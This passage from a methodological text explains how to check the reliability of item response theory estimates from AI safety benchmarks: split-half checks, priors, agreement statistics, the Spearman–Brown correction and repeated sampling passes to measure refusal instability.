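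An entire fit can also fail. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes a 2PL fit to just 15 language models, with a penalty that pulled each α towards 1. The penalty kept every α at or below 1.70, but the fit had not converged after 333 iterations. Abilities ran from −15.9 to 11.1 and difficulties from −31.9 to 25.2. Very steep curves need a large product α(θ − β), and since the penalty limited α, the optimizer increased the distance between θ and β. Abilities and difficulties therefore need priors as well as discriminations do. The model ranking still had a rank correlation of 0.986, so a ranking that looks right does not prove that the fit worked.

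### How many models a fit needs

Takayama and Shimizu simulated 25 to 1,000 test-takers answering 100 items. With 100 or more test-takers, the errors in α and β fell in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of test-takers. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many models, and fitting only half of a pool increases the error by about 41%. Extra passes reduce the noise in each configuration's results without increasing N.

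Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, ran a much larger set of simulations to find out when IRT works on AI benchmarks. They took item parameters and distributions of model ability from six widely used benchmarks and generated response matrices under three IRT models. They then compared four ways of estimating the parameters:

- marginal maximum likelihood, the classical method, which averages over an assumed distribution of abilities
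- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of parameters
- variational inference, a faster approximation
- a neural network estimator

Across 18,000 simulation conditions, Jiang and colleagues found that classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. Scalable methods could still run, but they could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or when abilities were far from normally distributed.

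Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, also reports from this work that 30 test-takers are too few to recover item parameters well, and that researchers should test recovery by simulating data from their own fitted model. The sample size matters especially for split checks, because splitting the 61 configurations in the MultiJail study would leave about 30 in each half, and many of those would share a base model.

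A pool that is too small for a 2PL may still be large enough to estimate difficulty alone, so thirty is not a universal threshold. In his own simulations, Bulut used only 27 or 54 test-takers, each a coding agent that combined one of 15 language models with one of six scaffolds (programs that supply a model's tools and prompts). Estimated task difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. His model, an extension of the Rasch model, had no discriminations to estimate.

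Clustered abilities make an item's curve hard to estimate, because the estimate depends on data from configurations whose ability is near the item's difficulty. If most configurations are very safe, a few are very unsafe and none lie between, we can tell from the data that an item separates the two groups, but not where in the gap its difficulty lies. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models had safe-response rates above 0.95, so the other ten provide most of the information about the harder end of the group's failures. About 9% of random splits would put eight or more of those ten in one half. Stratifying the split by raw safe-response rate prevents this.

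Simulating from a fitted model also provides a benchmark for a split check. The researcher treats the estimates from the full data as the true values, generates new response matrices from them, and splits and refits each matrix exactly like the real one. If the simulated halves correlate at only 0.6, a correlation of 0.6 in the real data is about as high as the design allows. A much lower correlation in the real data suggests that the IRT model does not fit.

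### Why the highest discriminations fall in the other half

When no more models are available, priors can at least keep the estimates finite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put a log-normal prior on α and a normal prior on the item's intercept, −αβ, which is the log-odds of a safe response at average ability. The log-normal prior makes extremely large values of α improbable, so an item that divides the models perfectly gets a high but finite estimate.

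In the retention experiment described earlier, the top 25 AdvBench items kept 68% of their discrimination in the other half of the models with these priors, up from 28%. The gain on HarmBench was similar.

Part of the loss without priors would occur even if nothing had diverged. An estimated α is the true value plus an error, and selecting the highest estimates favors items with large positive errors. In the other half, the same items have new errors, which average zero, so their estimates are lower on average.

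Suppose a benchmark has 500 items, each with a true α of 1, and the estimation errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. The top 25 items are the top 5%, which in a normal distribution average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean. Their mean α would be 2.03 in the half used to select them and 1.00 in the other half, so they would keep 49% of their mean α even though all the items have the same true value. If the true values also varied with a standard deviation of 0.5, reliability would be 0.5 and the top items would keep 70% of their mean α.

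The example is close in size to AdvBench, which has 520 items. Without priors, retention was 28%, which is lower than the example gives for items with no real differences. This suggests that the largest estimates without priors came from items whose α had diverged or nearly diverged. With priors, retention rose to 68%, but a reliability of 0.5 would produce about the same retention in the example.

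Retention can also rise without the estimates becoming more informative. If every item has a true α of 1, as in the earlier case, a prior that shrinks each estimate's distance from 1 to a fifth of its original size raises retention from 49% to 83%, because the top 25 items now average 1.21 in one half and 1.00 in the other. The data still provide no basis for distinguishing any two items, and the correlation between the halves would be zero with or without the prior. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that their priors left most of the parameter distribution unchanged, so uniform shrinkage probably explains little of their gain, but reporting a correlation alongside retention is still safer.

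Anyone who selects items by α should therefore take the published discriminations from models that played no part in the selection.

### When the prior produces the agreement

Both fits use the same prior, which can make their estimates agree even when the data do not. This is a particular risk in small samples, where the responses often carry little information about the parameters (*A supervised learning approach to estimating IRT models in small samples*, 2026).

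The prior also affects the estimates from each half more than those from the full data. Cong and colleagues used a penalty on difficulty equivalent to a normal prior with a variance of 1. In their model, one response adds at most 0.25 to the information about an item's difficulty, while the prior adds 1. With eight models in a half, the responses add at most 2, so the prior contributes at least a third of the total information. With all 17 models, it contributes at least 19%.

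How much this inflates agreement depends on the statistic and the prior. Shrinking all estimates by the same factor leaves the correlation unchanged but reduces absolute differences. A prior that shrinks most effects almost to zero, such as the horseshoe prior, can therefore produce tiny absolute differences whether or not the data support them.

A prior with different means for different groups of items can also inflate the correlation. Suppose half the prompts are in English, with a prior mean difficulty of −1, and half are in Swahili, with a prior mean of 1. Suppose also that the responses contribute only noise with a variance of 1, and each estimate is 80% prior mean and 20% noise. The prior means contribute 0.64 to the variance of the estimates and the noise contributes 0.04, so two independent fits correlate at 0.64/0.68, or 0.94. The correlation within each language is zero, so computing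 it separately for each language would expose the problem.

A similar dependence on the prior appears in Bulut's analysis of 166 coding-agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. Bulut divides each agent's ability into parts for its language model, its scaffold and the particular pair. Of the 111 models, 93 appear with only one scaffold, so for most runs the data can't separate the model's part from the scaffold's. Bulut notes that the prior mostly determines the division. Scaffolds accounted for 38% of the variance in ability across all runs, but 14% among the 35 runs in which models and scaffolds were properly crossed. Splitting the 500 tasks in two would not reveal this dependence, because both halves would contain the same uncrossed pairs and the prior would divide their abilities in much the same way.

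The estimation method can make the prior stronger than the researcher intended. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* reports that when two-parameter (2PL) models were fitted by variational inference, the prior dominated the updates from the data. The researchers instead searched directly for the most probable parameters and kept variational inference only for the one-parameter model, where both methods gave very similar results. If a fit hardly moves from its starting values, two fits that start from the same values will also agree, so each fit should use a different random seed.

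Refitting both parts with wider priors is the most direct test of how much their agreement depends on the prior. If the correlation falls sharply while the fits still converge, much of the original agreement came from the prior. If the fits no longer converge, the data were too weak to estimate those parameters without the narrower priors.

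## Computing agreement between the two sets of estimates

Several statistics measure how well two sets of estimates agree, and they can indicate quite different levels of agreement for the same data. The made-up abilities below come from a random split of a benchmark's items, with a separate fit to each half. Each fit sets the zero point of its scale at the mean difficulty of its own items. The prompts in half 2 happen to be easier, so the configurations look 0.5 safer there on average. Aligning the two sets by mean and standard deviation removes this shift.

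| Configuration | Half 1 | Half 2, as fitted | Half 2, aligned | Difference after alignment | Rank in half 1 | Rank in half 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.2 | −0.7 | −1.2 | 0.0 | 8 | 8 |
| B | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.1 | 7 | 7 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 6 | 6 |
| D | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 4 | 5 |
| F | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3 | 2 |
| G | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 2 | 3 |
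| H | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | | |
| Standard deviation | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | | | |

### Correlations and differences

Pearson's r measures how closely the pairs of estimates follow a straight line. For each configuration, we multiply the two estimates' deviations from their respective means. We then add up these products and divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations. Here the products add up to 4.39 and both sums of squares are 4.48, so r = 4.39/4.48 = 0.98.

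Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is Pearson's r computed on ranks, so it measures whether the two halves put the configurations in the same order. If there are no ties and d is a configuration's difference in rank, then:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

D and E swap ranks between the halves, and so do F and G. Each of the four has d² = 1, so ρ = 1 − 24/504 = 0.95.

In a small pool, a high ρ is compatible with a lot of reshuffling. Spagliardi and colleagues used ρ to test whether a small subset of a safety benchmark ranks ten held-out models in the same order as the full benchmark, with 0.90 as their target. If we take a list of ten models and swap first with second, third with fourth and so on, every model changes rank and ρ is still 0.94. (Their subsets are also part of the full benchmark, so these values measure how well a benchmark can be shortened, not its reliability.)

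After alignment, the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of estimates is 0.15 and the mean absolute difference is 0.125, both in units of θ. The first is larger because squaring gives more weight to big differences. Both estimates contribute error to each difference, so the typical error of a single estimate is 0.15/√2, or about 0.11. Two configurations in the same half therefore need to differ by about 0.3 before we can be reasonably sure of their order. The gap between D and E does not clearly exceed this, and neither does the gap between F and G.

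When alignment has made the two standard deviations equal, r determines the root-mean-square difference completely. If S is the shared standard deviation, the mean squared difference is S² + S² − 2rS², so:

root-mean-square difference = S√(2(1 − r))

The difference is still useful because it has a unit. The results that Cong and colleagues reported for language models grading SciEntsBank answers imply a standard deviation of about 0.57 for ability and 0.92 for difficulty, so a typical disagreement was 9% of a standard deviation for ability and 65% for difficulty.

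### Consistency and absolute agreement

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, estimates reliability directly as a share of variance. It has several forms. The absolute-agreement form counts a shift between the two measurements as error, and the consistency form does not.

Both forms use mean squares from an analysis of variance. In the example, as fitted, the mean square is 1.267 between configurations (MSB), 1.000 between halves (MSH) and 0.013 for what remains (MSE). *Methodological and Statistical Considerations for the National Children's Study* gives the formulas, here with k = 2 halves and n = 8 configurations:

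consistency ICC = (MSB − MSE) / (MSB + (k − 1)MSE) = 0.98

absolute-agreement ICC = (MSB − MSE) / (MSB + (k − 1)MSE + k(MSH − MSE)/n) = 0.82

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing these two ICCs along with the classical one-way ICC, which has no separate term for a shift and is 0.81 here. If all three are nearly equal, there is no systematic shift. If the consistency ICC is well above the absolute-agreement ICC, there is a systematic shift, which researchers can confirm with an F-test on MSH/MSE. In the example, that ratio is about 78, far above the 5% threshold of 5.6.

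This shift exists only because each fit has its own origin, and after alignment all three ICCs are 0.98. If anchor prompts had put the two fits on a common scale, the same gap between 0.98 and 0.82 would be evidence of a real change.

The choice between consistency and absolute agreement depends on how the scores will be used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains that when people rate photographs, consistency is enough for picking the highest-rated faces, but selecting every face above a fixed score requires absolute agreement. A safety threshold also requires absolute agreement. If a developer released only configurations with θ of at least 0.5, three would pass on the estimates from half 1 and five on the unaligned estimates from half 2, although the two rankings are nearly the same.

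### Overlap among the top items

A researcher who wants the 100 most discriminating prompts, or the 100 largest cross-lingual gaps, mainly needs to know whether both fits select the same ones. The Jaccard index measures this as the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It works for configurations too. In the example, the two safest configurations in half 1 are G and H, and in half 2 they are F and H, so the index is 1/3. For the top three it is 1, and for the top four it is 3/5. Because the index can change sharply with the length of the list, k, the researcher should choose k in advance or report the index for several values of k.

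The overlap expected by chance depends on how much of the pool each list contains. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* compares the most informative half of the items under different IRT models. On the mathematics benchmark, the lists from the one- and two-parameter models had a median Jaccard index of 0.40, compared with about 0.33 for two random halves. This corresponds to sharing 57% of their items, compared with 50% by chance.

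Zhang and colleagues found nearly the same Jaccard index, 0.38, for the 100 largest cross-lingual gaps when they changed their model's reference language, but the agreement is much stronger. The two lists shared about 55 items. Because each list is a small part of the pool, random lists would share only three or four, for an index of 0.018. A Jaccard index is therefore hard to interpret without its chance level.

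### From half the data to all of it

A split-half correlation measures the reliability of estimates based on half the data, but researchers usually publish estimates based on all of it. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910, predicts how reliability changes with the amount of data.

Suppose n parts measure the same true score T with independent errors. If the true scores have variance V_T and the errors in each part have variance V_E, the reliability of one part is r = V_T / (V_T + V_E). If we average the n parts, T stays the same and the error variance falls to V_E/n. The reliability of the average is:

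r' = V_T / (V_T + V_E/n)

Dividing the top and bottom by V_T + V_E turns V_T into r and V_E into 1 − r. Multiplying both by n then gives:

r' = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For two halves, n = 2 and r' = 2r/(1 + r), so the correlation of 0.98 in the example becomes 0.99. The gain is larger when reliability is lower. In an example from Stanford AIMS Lab, a benchmark with a reliability of 0.80 at 50 items reaches 0.89 at 100 items and 0.94 at 200.

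"Length" in this formula means the number of whatever the researcher split. For θ in an item split, it is the number of items. For α and β in a split of the configurations, it is the number of configurations. In the study of translated mathematics problems, the split-half correlation of 0.614 for discrimination becomes a reliability of about 0.76 for all 102 models. We can also solve the formula for n:

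n = r'(1 − r) / (r(1 − r'))

Reaching 0.90 would take roughly 290 models, about 5.7 times as many as in one half. These figures are rough because the formula is only approximate for rank correlations, as *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) notes.

The corrected reliability also helps show whether noise can explain a low correlation between two different quantities. Noise multiplies a true correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, the corrected reliability of the per-question changes on MMLU-Pro was at least 0.75 for all eight models. A true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still appear as at least 0.22. The observed correlations were close to zero, so noise was not the explanation.

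Discriminations in different languages have a correlation of about 0.10. Their reliability is 0.76 in each language, so correcting for noise raises the correlation only to about 0.13, and noise explains very little of the mismatch.

By the same rule, estimates can correlate better with an outside measure than with each other. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* tests whether language models can predict how people answer survey questions. For differences by ideology, estimates from two random halves of the human respondents correlated at 0.35, but one model's predictions correlated at 0.47 with the estimates from a half. This is possible because the predictions contain no sampling noise, so their correlation with a half can be as high as the square root of the reliability, √0.35, or 0.59.

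### When the halves are not parallel

The derivation assumes parallel halves, with the same true abilities, equal error variances and independent errors.

Unequal error variances usually cause only a modest error in the reliability predicted by the Spearman-Brown formula. Suppose true abilities have a variance of 1, while the errors have a variance of 0.2 in one half and 0.8 in the other. The halves then correlate at 0.68, and the formula predicts a reliability of 0.81 for the full data. A 2PL fit to all the items would give the more informative half more weight, which reduces the error variance to 0.16 and raises reliability to 0.86, so the prediction is too low by 0.05.

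Errors shared by the two halves inflate the reliability estimate. If translations of one prompt land in both halves, the correlation is already too high before the Spearman-Brown formula raises it further. Using the formula to predict the reliability of a longer benchmark also assumes that the new items are as informative as the old ones. Doubling a benchmark with prompts that every model refuses would not make its scores more reliable.

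When there are many splits, the result depends slightly on whether the correlations are corrected before or after averaging. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) defines its estimator as the average of the corrected correlations. In the earlier example with six English and Swahili prompts, the ten possible splits had an average correlation of 0.62. Correcting that average gives 0.77, while correcting each split first gives 0.73. Because the formula's curve bends downward, correcting the average always gives the higher figure unless all the splits have the same correlation. Researchers should report which order they used.

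### Cronbach's alpha and the set of all splits

For a benchmark with M items, Cronbach's alpha is:

alpha = (M / (M − 1)) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total is the sum of the item variances, and alpha is zero. The more the items rise and fall together across configurations, the larger the variance of the total. In the six-prompt example, the item variances add up to 1.31 and the total has a variance of 3.19, so alpha is 1.2 × (1 − 1.31/3.19), or 0.71.

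Alpha equals the average, over all split halves, of four times the covariance of the two halves divided by the variance of the total. Over the ten splits here, that average is 0.71. Textbooks often describe alpha as the average of all split-half coefficients after the Spearman–Brown correction, which was 0.73 here. The two averages are equal when the halves of each split have equal variances.

Alpha is the consistency intraclass correlation (ICC) for the average of several measurements. If we treat the two halves in the first table as two "items", this ICC is (MSB − MSE)/MSB = 0.99, the same as the Spearman–Brown result.

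*Standard Errors for Reliability Coefficients* cites a proof that alpha is a lower bound on reliability in classical test theory. Alpha underestimates reliability when items differ in how strongly they reflect ability, as safety prompts do. Stanford AIMS Lab therefore recommends McDonald's omega, which lets that strength vary by item.

Alpha is a lower bound on reliability only if the items' errors are independent. A benchmark made of near-copies of one prompt would have a very high alpha, and so would a benchmark whose makers kept only the items that happened to agree in their data. To check for the second problem, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* recomputes alpha from runs that were not used to choose the questionnaire's items. The range hardly changed, from 0.930–0.974 to 0.931–0.972.

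Alpha and omega measure the reliability of total or average scores, which on a safety benchmark means the raw safe-response rate. They don't directly measure the reliability of θ from a 2PL fit, and they give no information about β, α or τ.

### The precision that IRT reports by itself

An IRT fit can estimate the error in θ without a split. Under the 2PL, each item provides this much information about a configuration:

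information from one item = α²P(1 − P)

P is the configuration's probability of a safe response. The test information, I(θ), is the sum of the item information over all items, and the standard error of θ is 1/√I(θ).

With 100 items at α = 1.5 and β = 0.2, a configuration with θ = 1 has P = 0.77 on each item, so each item provides 0.40 units of information. The total is 40 and the standard error is 0.16. At θ = 4, P is 0.997 and the total information is only 0.75, so the standard error is 1.16. The items are far too easy for this configuration, so its few unsafe answers give only a rough estimate of how safe it is.

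To turn standard errors into a reliability, we compare them with the spread of true abilities. If that spread has a variance of V_T, marginal reliability is approximately:

marginal reliability = V_T / (V_T + average squared standard error)

With V_T = 1, reliability would be 0.98 if every model in the pool had a standard error of 0.16, and 0.43 if every standard error were 1.16. A single coefficient for a mixed pool averages over this difference, so a benchmark can have high overall reliability and still be poor at separating its safest models.

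Rules of thumb for the standard error also depend on the spread of true abilities. *Advances in measuring pediatric overall health*, which applies IRT to a children's health questionnaire, treats a standard error below 0.32 as a reliability of at least 0.90. The reliability is 1 − 0.32² because the true abilities have a variance of 1 and the standard error is the posterior standard deviation. If the abilities had a standard deviation of 0.70, the same standard error would mean a reliability of only 0.79.

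*Asymptotic standard errors for reliability coefficients in item response theory* (Sung and Liu, 2026) distinguishes several reliability coefficients with similar names. One definition of marginal reliability equals the correlation between estimates from two parallel tests, which a split-half check tries to measure. The version based on test information is an approximation that becomes exact only for an infinitely long test. "Empirical reliability", which the widely used mirt software package reports, estimates the share of variance in true ability that the answers can predict. Two papers may therefore report slightly different reliabilities for the same data, so each should specify which coefficient it uses.

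The information-based figure assumes that the IRT model is correct, that the item parameters have no error, and that a configuration's answers are independent once we know its ability. A split-half check needs fewer assumptions, so comparing the two helps test the others. In the first example, the differences between halves implied an error of about 0.11 in each estimate. If the standard error from each fit had been 0.04, at least one of the assumptions would be wrong.

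Translated prompts could easily produce such a gap. An IRT fit to MultiJail that treats all 3,150 items as independent counts each of the 315 prompts ten times. In the extreme case where all ten versions of a prompt always got the same result, the true standard error would be √10, or about 3.2, times the reported one. Only a split that keeps all versions of a prompt in the same half would show that the reported error is too small.

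### Similar models have a lower correlation

Even a correctly computed r can mislead, because reliability depends on how much true ability varies among the models in the pool. If the errors in θ have a standard deviation of 0.07, reliability is 0.99 when true abilities have a standard deviation of 0.70, about the spread that Zhang and colleagues found on MultiJail. With the same errors, reliability falls to 0.67 in a pool of similar models whose true abilities have a standard deviation of 0.10.

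In both pools, two estimates of the same configuration typically differ by about 0.10. This is much smaller than the differences between configurations in the first pool, but as large as a typical difference from the mean in the second. If two models truly differ by 0.10, their estimates are in the wrong order about 16% of the time.

Psychometricians call this effect range restriction. It matters whenever someone uses a coefficient from a wide pool to justify a comparison within a narrow one, such as a choice between two leading models or two versions of the same model. The remedy is to compute the coefficient within the relevant subgroup and report the size of the error next to it. In the first table, r is 0.98 for all eight configurations but 0.81 for D, E, F and G.

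The subgroup should come from outside information, such as the developer or the release date. Selecting configurations because the averages of their two estimates are close to each other makes the correlation too low, even if the estimates are good. When those averages are nearly equal, a configuration with a higher estimate in one half must have a lower one in the other.

### A few extreme values can carry the correlation

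Suppose seven configurations have abilities of −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in one half, and 0.1, −0.3, 0.2, −0.1, 0.3, −0.2 and 0 in the other. Pearson's r is exactly zero. Adding an eighth, much less safe configuration with an ability of −3 in both halves raises r to 0.97, even though the estimates for the other seven are still uncorrelated.

Spearman's ρ for the eight configurations is 0.33. Ranking limits the influence of the extreme configuration because it is only one place below the next, however unsafe it is. But ρ is still above zero, so ranking doesn't remove that influence completely. The researcher should also plot the pairs and recompute r leaving out each configuration, or each group of related configurations, in turn. Here, r falls from 0.97 to zero when the eighth is left out.

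Real safety data contain such groups. In the MultiJail study, the non-reasoning Grok configurations had a mean θ of −0.36, compared with 0.92 for the field. Any benchmark that separates them from the rest will show some correlation from that separation alone.

Cross-lingual gaps have even more extreme values. Their median absolute size in the same study was 0.46, but a prompt about hot-wiring a car had gaps between 5.0 and 8.6 in seven languages. The Bengali translation asked how to warm the car up. A gap of 8 adds about 300 times as much to the sum of squares as a gap of 0.46. If both halves reproduce these few values, r for τ can be high even when the ordinary gaps are mostly noise. Computing ρ, and recomputing r without the extreme prompts, would show whether this has happened.

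### Near-duplicates and confidence intervals

A correlation from a limited number of test-takers needs a confidence interval. The standard method converts the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n test-takers, then computes the interval for z and converts its limits back to correlations. If r is 0.90, the 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 0.94 with 61 test-takers and from 0.73 to 0.97 with 16. These intervals are too narrow if some test-takers are near-duplicates, because the method assumes that test-takers are independent.

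The MultiJail study has 61 configurations of 16 base models, but its effective sample size is much closer to 16 than to 61. Zhang and colleagues found an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.997 for θ within base models. A common approximation for the effective sample size is n/(1 + (m − 1)ICC), where m is the average number of configurations per base model. With n = 61 and m = 3.8, it gives 16. The formula is meant for averages and is only a guide for correlations, but it shows how little the extra configurations add.

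Bootstrap resampling by base model gives a more realistic interval. The researcher draws 16 base models at random with replacement. The sample includes all configurations of each drawn model, with both estimates for each configuration. The researcher computes the coefficient for the sample and repeats the procedure a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. This method works for r, ρ and the ICC. Resampling the 61 configurations individually would make the interval too narrow again, because nearly every sample would include most of the base models. With only 16 base models, the interval is still rough.

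For β, α and τ, the estimates are paired by item, and the resampling method depends on which source of uncertainty the interval should cover. To cover the choice of prompts, the researcher resamples prompts, keeping all language versions of each together. To cover the choice of models, the researcher resamples base models and refits both halves each time. If a base model is drawn more than once, all its copies must go into the same half, because otherwise the two halves would share its answers.

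## Repeating the passes to measure randomness in the answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software that runs it picks one at random according to those probabilities. The first few tokens often decide whether the answer is a refusal, because each later token depends on the ones before it. If the openings that lead to compliance with a harmful request have a combined probability of 10%, the model will comply with the same prompt on about one run in ten and refuse on the rest.

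Each cell of the response matrix records one such draw. On a single pass, the cell for this prompt contains a 1 or a 0, and neither shows that the true probability is 0.9. If p is the true probability of a safe answer, the safe rate observed over k passes has a standard error of:

√(p(1 − p) / k)

For p = 0.9, the standard error is 0.30 with one pass, 0.13 with five and 0.09 with ten. Halving the standard error requires four times as many passes.

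This noise affects θ much less than β and τ, because each θ is estimated from far more cells. Suppose every answer on one pass of MultiJail had a 95% chance of being safe. A configuration's safe rate over all 3,150 cells would have a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, or about 0.08 in log-odds. For one prompt in one language, with 61 cells, the standard error would be 2.8 percentage points, or about 0.6 in log-odds. Extra passes therefore improve the estimates of β and τ the most.

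### How often a safety decision changes

*The Instability of Safety* tested four open-weight models on 876 harmful prompts. A language model judge labeled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. A prompt "flips" if its label differs between runs. Across all 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, 18–28% of prompts flipped, depending on the model.

Part of that comes from the changes of temperature, which count as different configurations. Over the five seeds at each fixed temperature, *The Instability of Safety* reports these flip rates:

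| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Many flips are between a partial answer and another label. Some of these flips disappear in a response matrix that records only safe and unsafe results. Counting partial answers as refusals lowered the average flip rate over all 20 runs from 24.9% to 11.4%, and counting them as compliance lowered it to 17.8%.

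Flip rates from different studies are hard to compare because they rise with the number of passes. A prompt with a 90% chance of a safe answer has a 41% chance of flipping at least once in five passes and an 88% chance in twenty. The expected share of items on which two passes disagree does not depend on the number of passes. If an item has probability p of a safe answer, two passes disagree on it with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when p = 0.9.

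Instability also varies widely by topic. Of 112 copyright-related requests, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of their 20 labels agreed, while none of the 15 self-harm prompts were unstable. A benchmark with many copyright-related requests therefore needs more passes than one made up of blunt requests that nearly every model refuses.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority label of five runs on 98.7% of prompts at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Using three runs raised agreement at temperature 1.0 to 94.8%. These percentages are somewhat inflated because the sampled runs are among the five that determine the majority.

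### Carrying out the check

The pass-to-pass check has four steps:

1. Run every configuration on every item k times, with the same prompts, settings and judge. Store each answer with its pass number and date.
2. Divide the passes at random into disjoint sets.
3. Fit the IRT model to each set separately and put the estimates on one scale.
4. For each parameter, correlate the estimates from every pair of sets. Report the average, the lowest and the highest correlation, along with the typical difference.

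Each pass needs a new random seed, and the researcher should turn off any caching. If the software returns stored answers instead of generating new ones, the passes will agree perfectly even if new answers would have differed. Keeping each pass whole is also better than shuffling the answers within each cell. If a server problem affects one pass, shuffling spreads the affected answers across all the sets and hides the problem.

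Ten passes can form two sets of five, which give one correlation, or ten sets of one, which give 45. The 45 correlations come from only ten fits, so their range is not a confidence interval. Single-pass sets show how reliable an ordinary one-pass benchmark would be, while larger sets are less likely to produce failed fits. The Spearman–Brown formula converts the reliability for one number of passes to the reliability for another, where n is the new number divided by the old. If single passes correlate at 0.60, ten passes together have a reliability of about 0.94 with respect to randomness in the answers.

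The standard error that the software reports can be too small, because an ordinary IRT fit treats ten passes of the same prompt as ten independent pieces of evidence about θ. The same problem arises with translations of one prompt.

### How many passes are enough

Zhang and colleagues used a simulation to help choose ten passes. They generated response matrices in which a single dimension determined how safe each test-taker was, then varied the number of passes. For each matrix, they ran a principal component analysis, whose first component is the weighted combination of columns that captures the most variance. Without noise, the first component should capture nearly all the variance, because the simulated data have only one dimension. It captured 24% at one pass, 73% at ten and over 85% at thirty.

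This is close to what the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. If we treat the 24% as the reliability of one pass, the formula gives 76% for ten passes and 90% for thirty. Going from ten passes to thirty triples the cost for a much smaller improvement than going from one to ten. Zhang and colleagues describe ten as a balance between validity and cost.

The simulation's percentages depend on how random the simulated answers were and describe individual cells of the matrix, so they don't show that every safety study needs ten passes. θ averages over thousands of cells, so it can be reliable after one pass even when most of the variation between cells is noise. In the real data, estimates from different sets of passes correlated at 0.99 for θ but 0.89 for τ, because each τ estimate uses far fewer answers.

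Zhang and colleagues call their design "Pass@10", but in tests of code generation that name usually means the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds.

Across the ten passes, answers were also less certain in low-resource languages, which have relatively little text available for training. For each language, Zhang and colleagues measured how many prompts lay near the boundary between safe and unsafe, and the average entropy of the answers, which is zero when all ten agree and highest when they split evenly. Javanese, Bengali and Swahili had the most boundary prompts and high entropy, while English had the fewest boundary prompts and the lowest entropy.

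Some of this uncertainty may come from the judging. In a separate comparison, three language models acting as judges had agreement beyond chance of 0.66 for Javanese and 0.68 for Bengali, compared with 0.78 for English. If answers in those languages are harder to judge, one judge's verdicts may also vary more between passes.

Two passes should therefore disagree on more items in Javanese than in English, but this doesn't necessarily make the Javanese difficulty estimates less precise. Under the 2PL, an answer is most informative when its probability of being safe is near 50%, so a prompt that produces mixed answers can have a more precise estimate of β than one that every configuration refuses.

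### Why temperature zero does not settle the matter

Repeated passes can produce different text even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. *The Instability of Safety* compared the five runs at temperature zero and found that Llama 3.1 8B produced exactly the same text every time for only 73% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 18%.

One cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If we add the two small numbers first, we get 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

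Rounding would not make answers vary if the computer always added the numbers in the same order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work by the company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the order often depends on other people's requests, because a server processes several requests together in a batch. The calculation for one request can therefore change slightly depending on its batch. If two tokens are almost tied, that small change can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

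Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, because the seed controls only the random draws. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) therefore studies changes in the token probabilities rather than in the final text. Changes in these probabilities can also affect answers at temperatures above zero.

The judge also adds noise. For 154 prompts, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses at temperature zero, but the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, still gave mixed labels for nine of them. These nine make up about 11% of the model's 81 flips at that temperature. The judge may also have caused some of the other flips, where the responses differed only slightly. A researcher can measure this noise directly by sending the same stored responses to the judge twice.

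Even if a model gave perfectly repeatable answers at temperature zero, those answers would not show how often it refuses at temperature 1.0. A prompt with a 55% chance of a refusal at temperature 1.0 and another with a 99% chance may both produce a refusal at temperature zero. At temperature 1.0, however, the model would fail to refuse the first prompt 45% of the time and the second only 1% of the time.

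### Passes in one session and passes weeks apart

Passes run in one afternoon measure only the system's randomness at that time. Providers sometimes update a hosted model without changing its name, and services that forward requests to several providers may send them to different servers.

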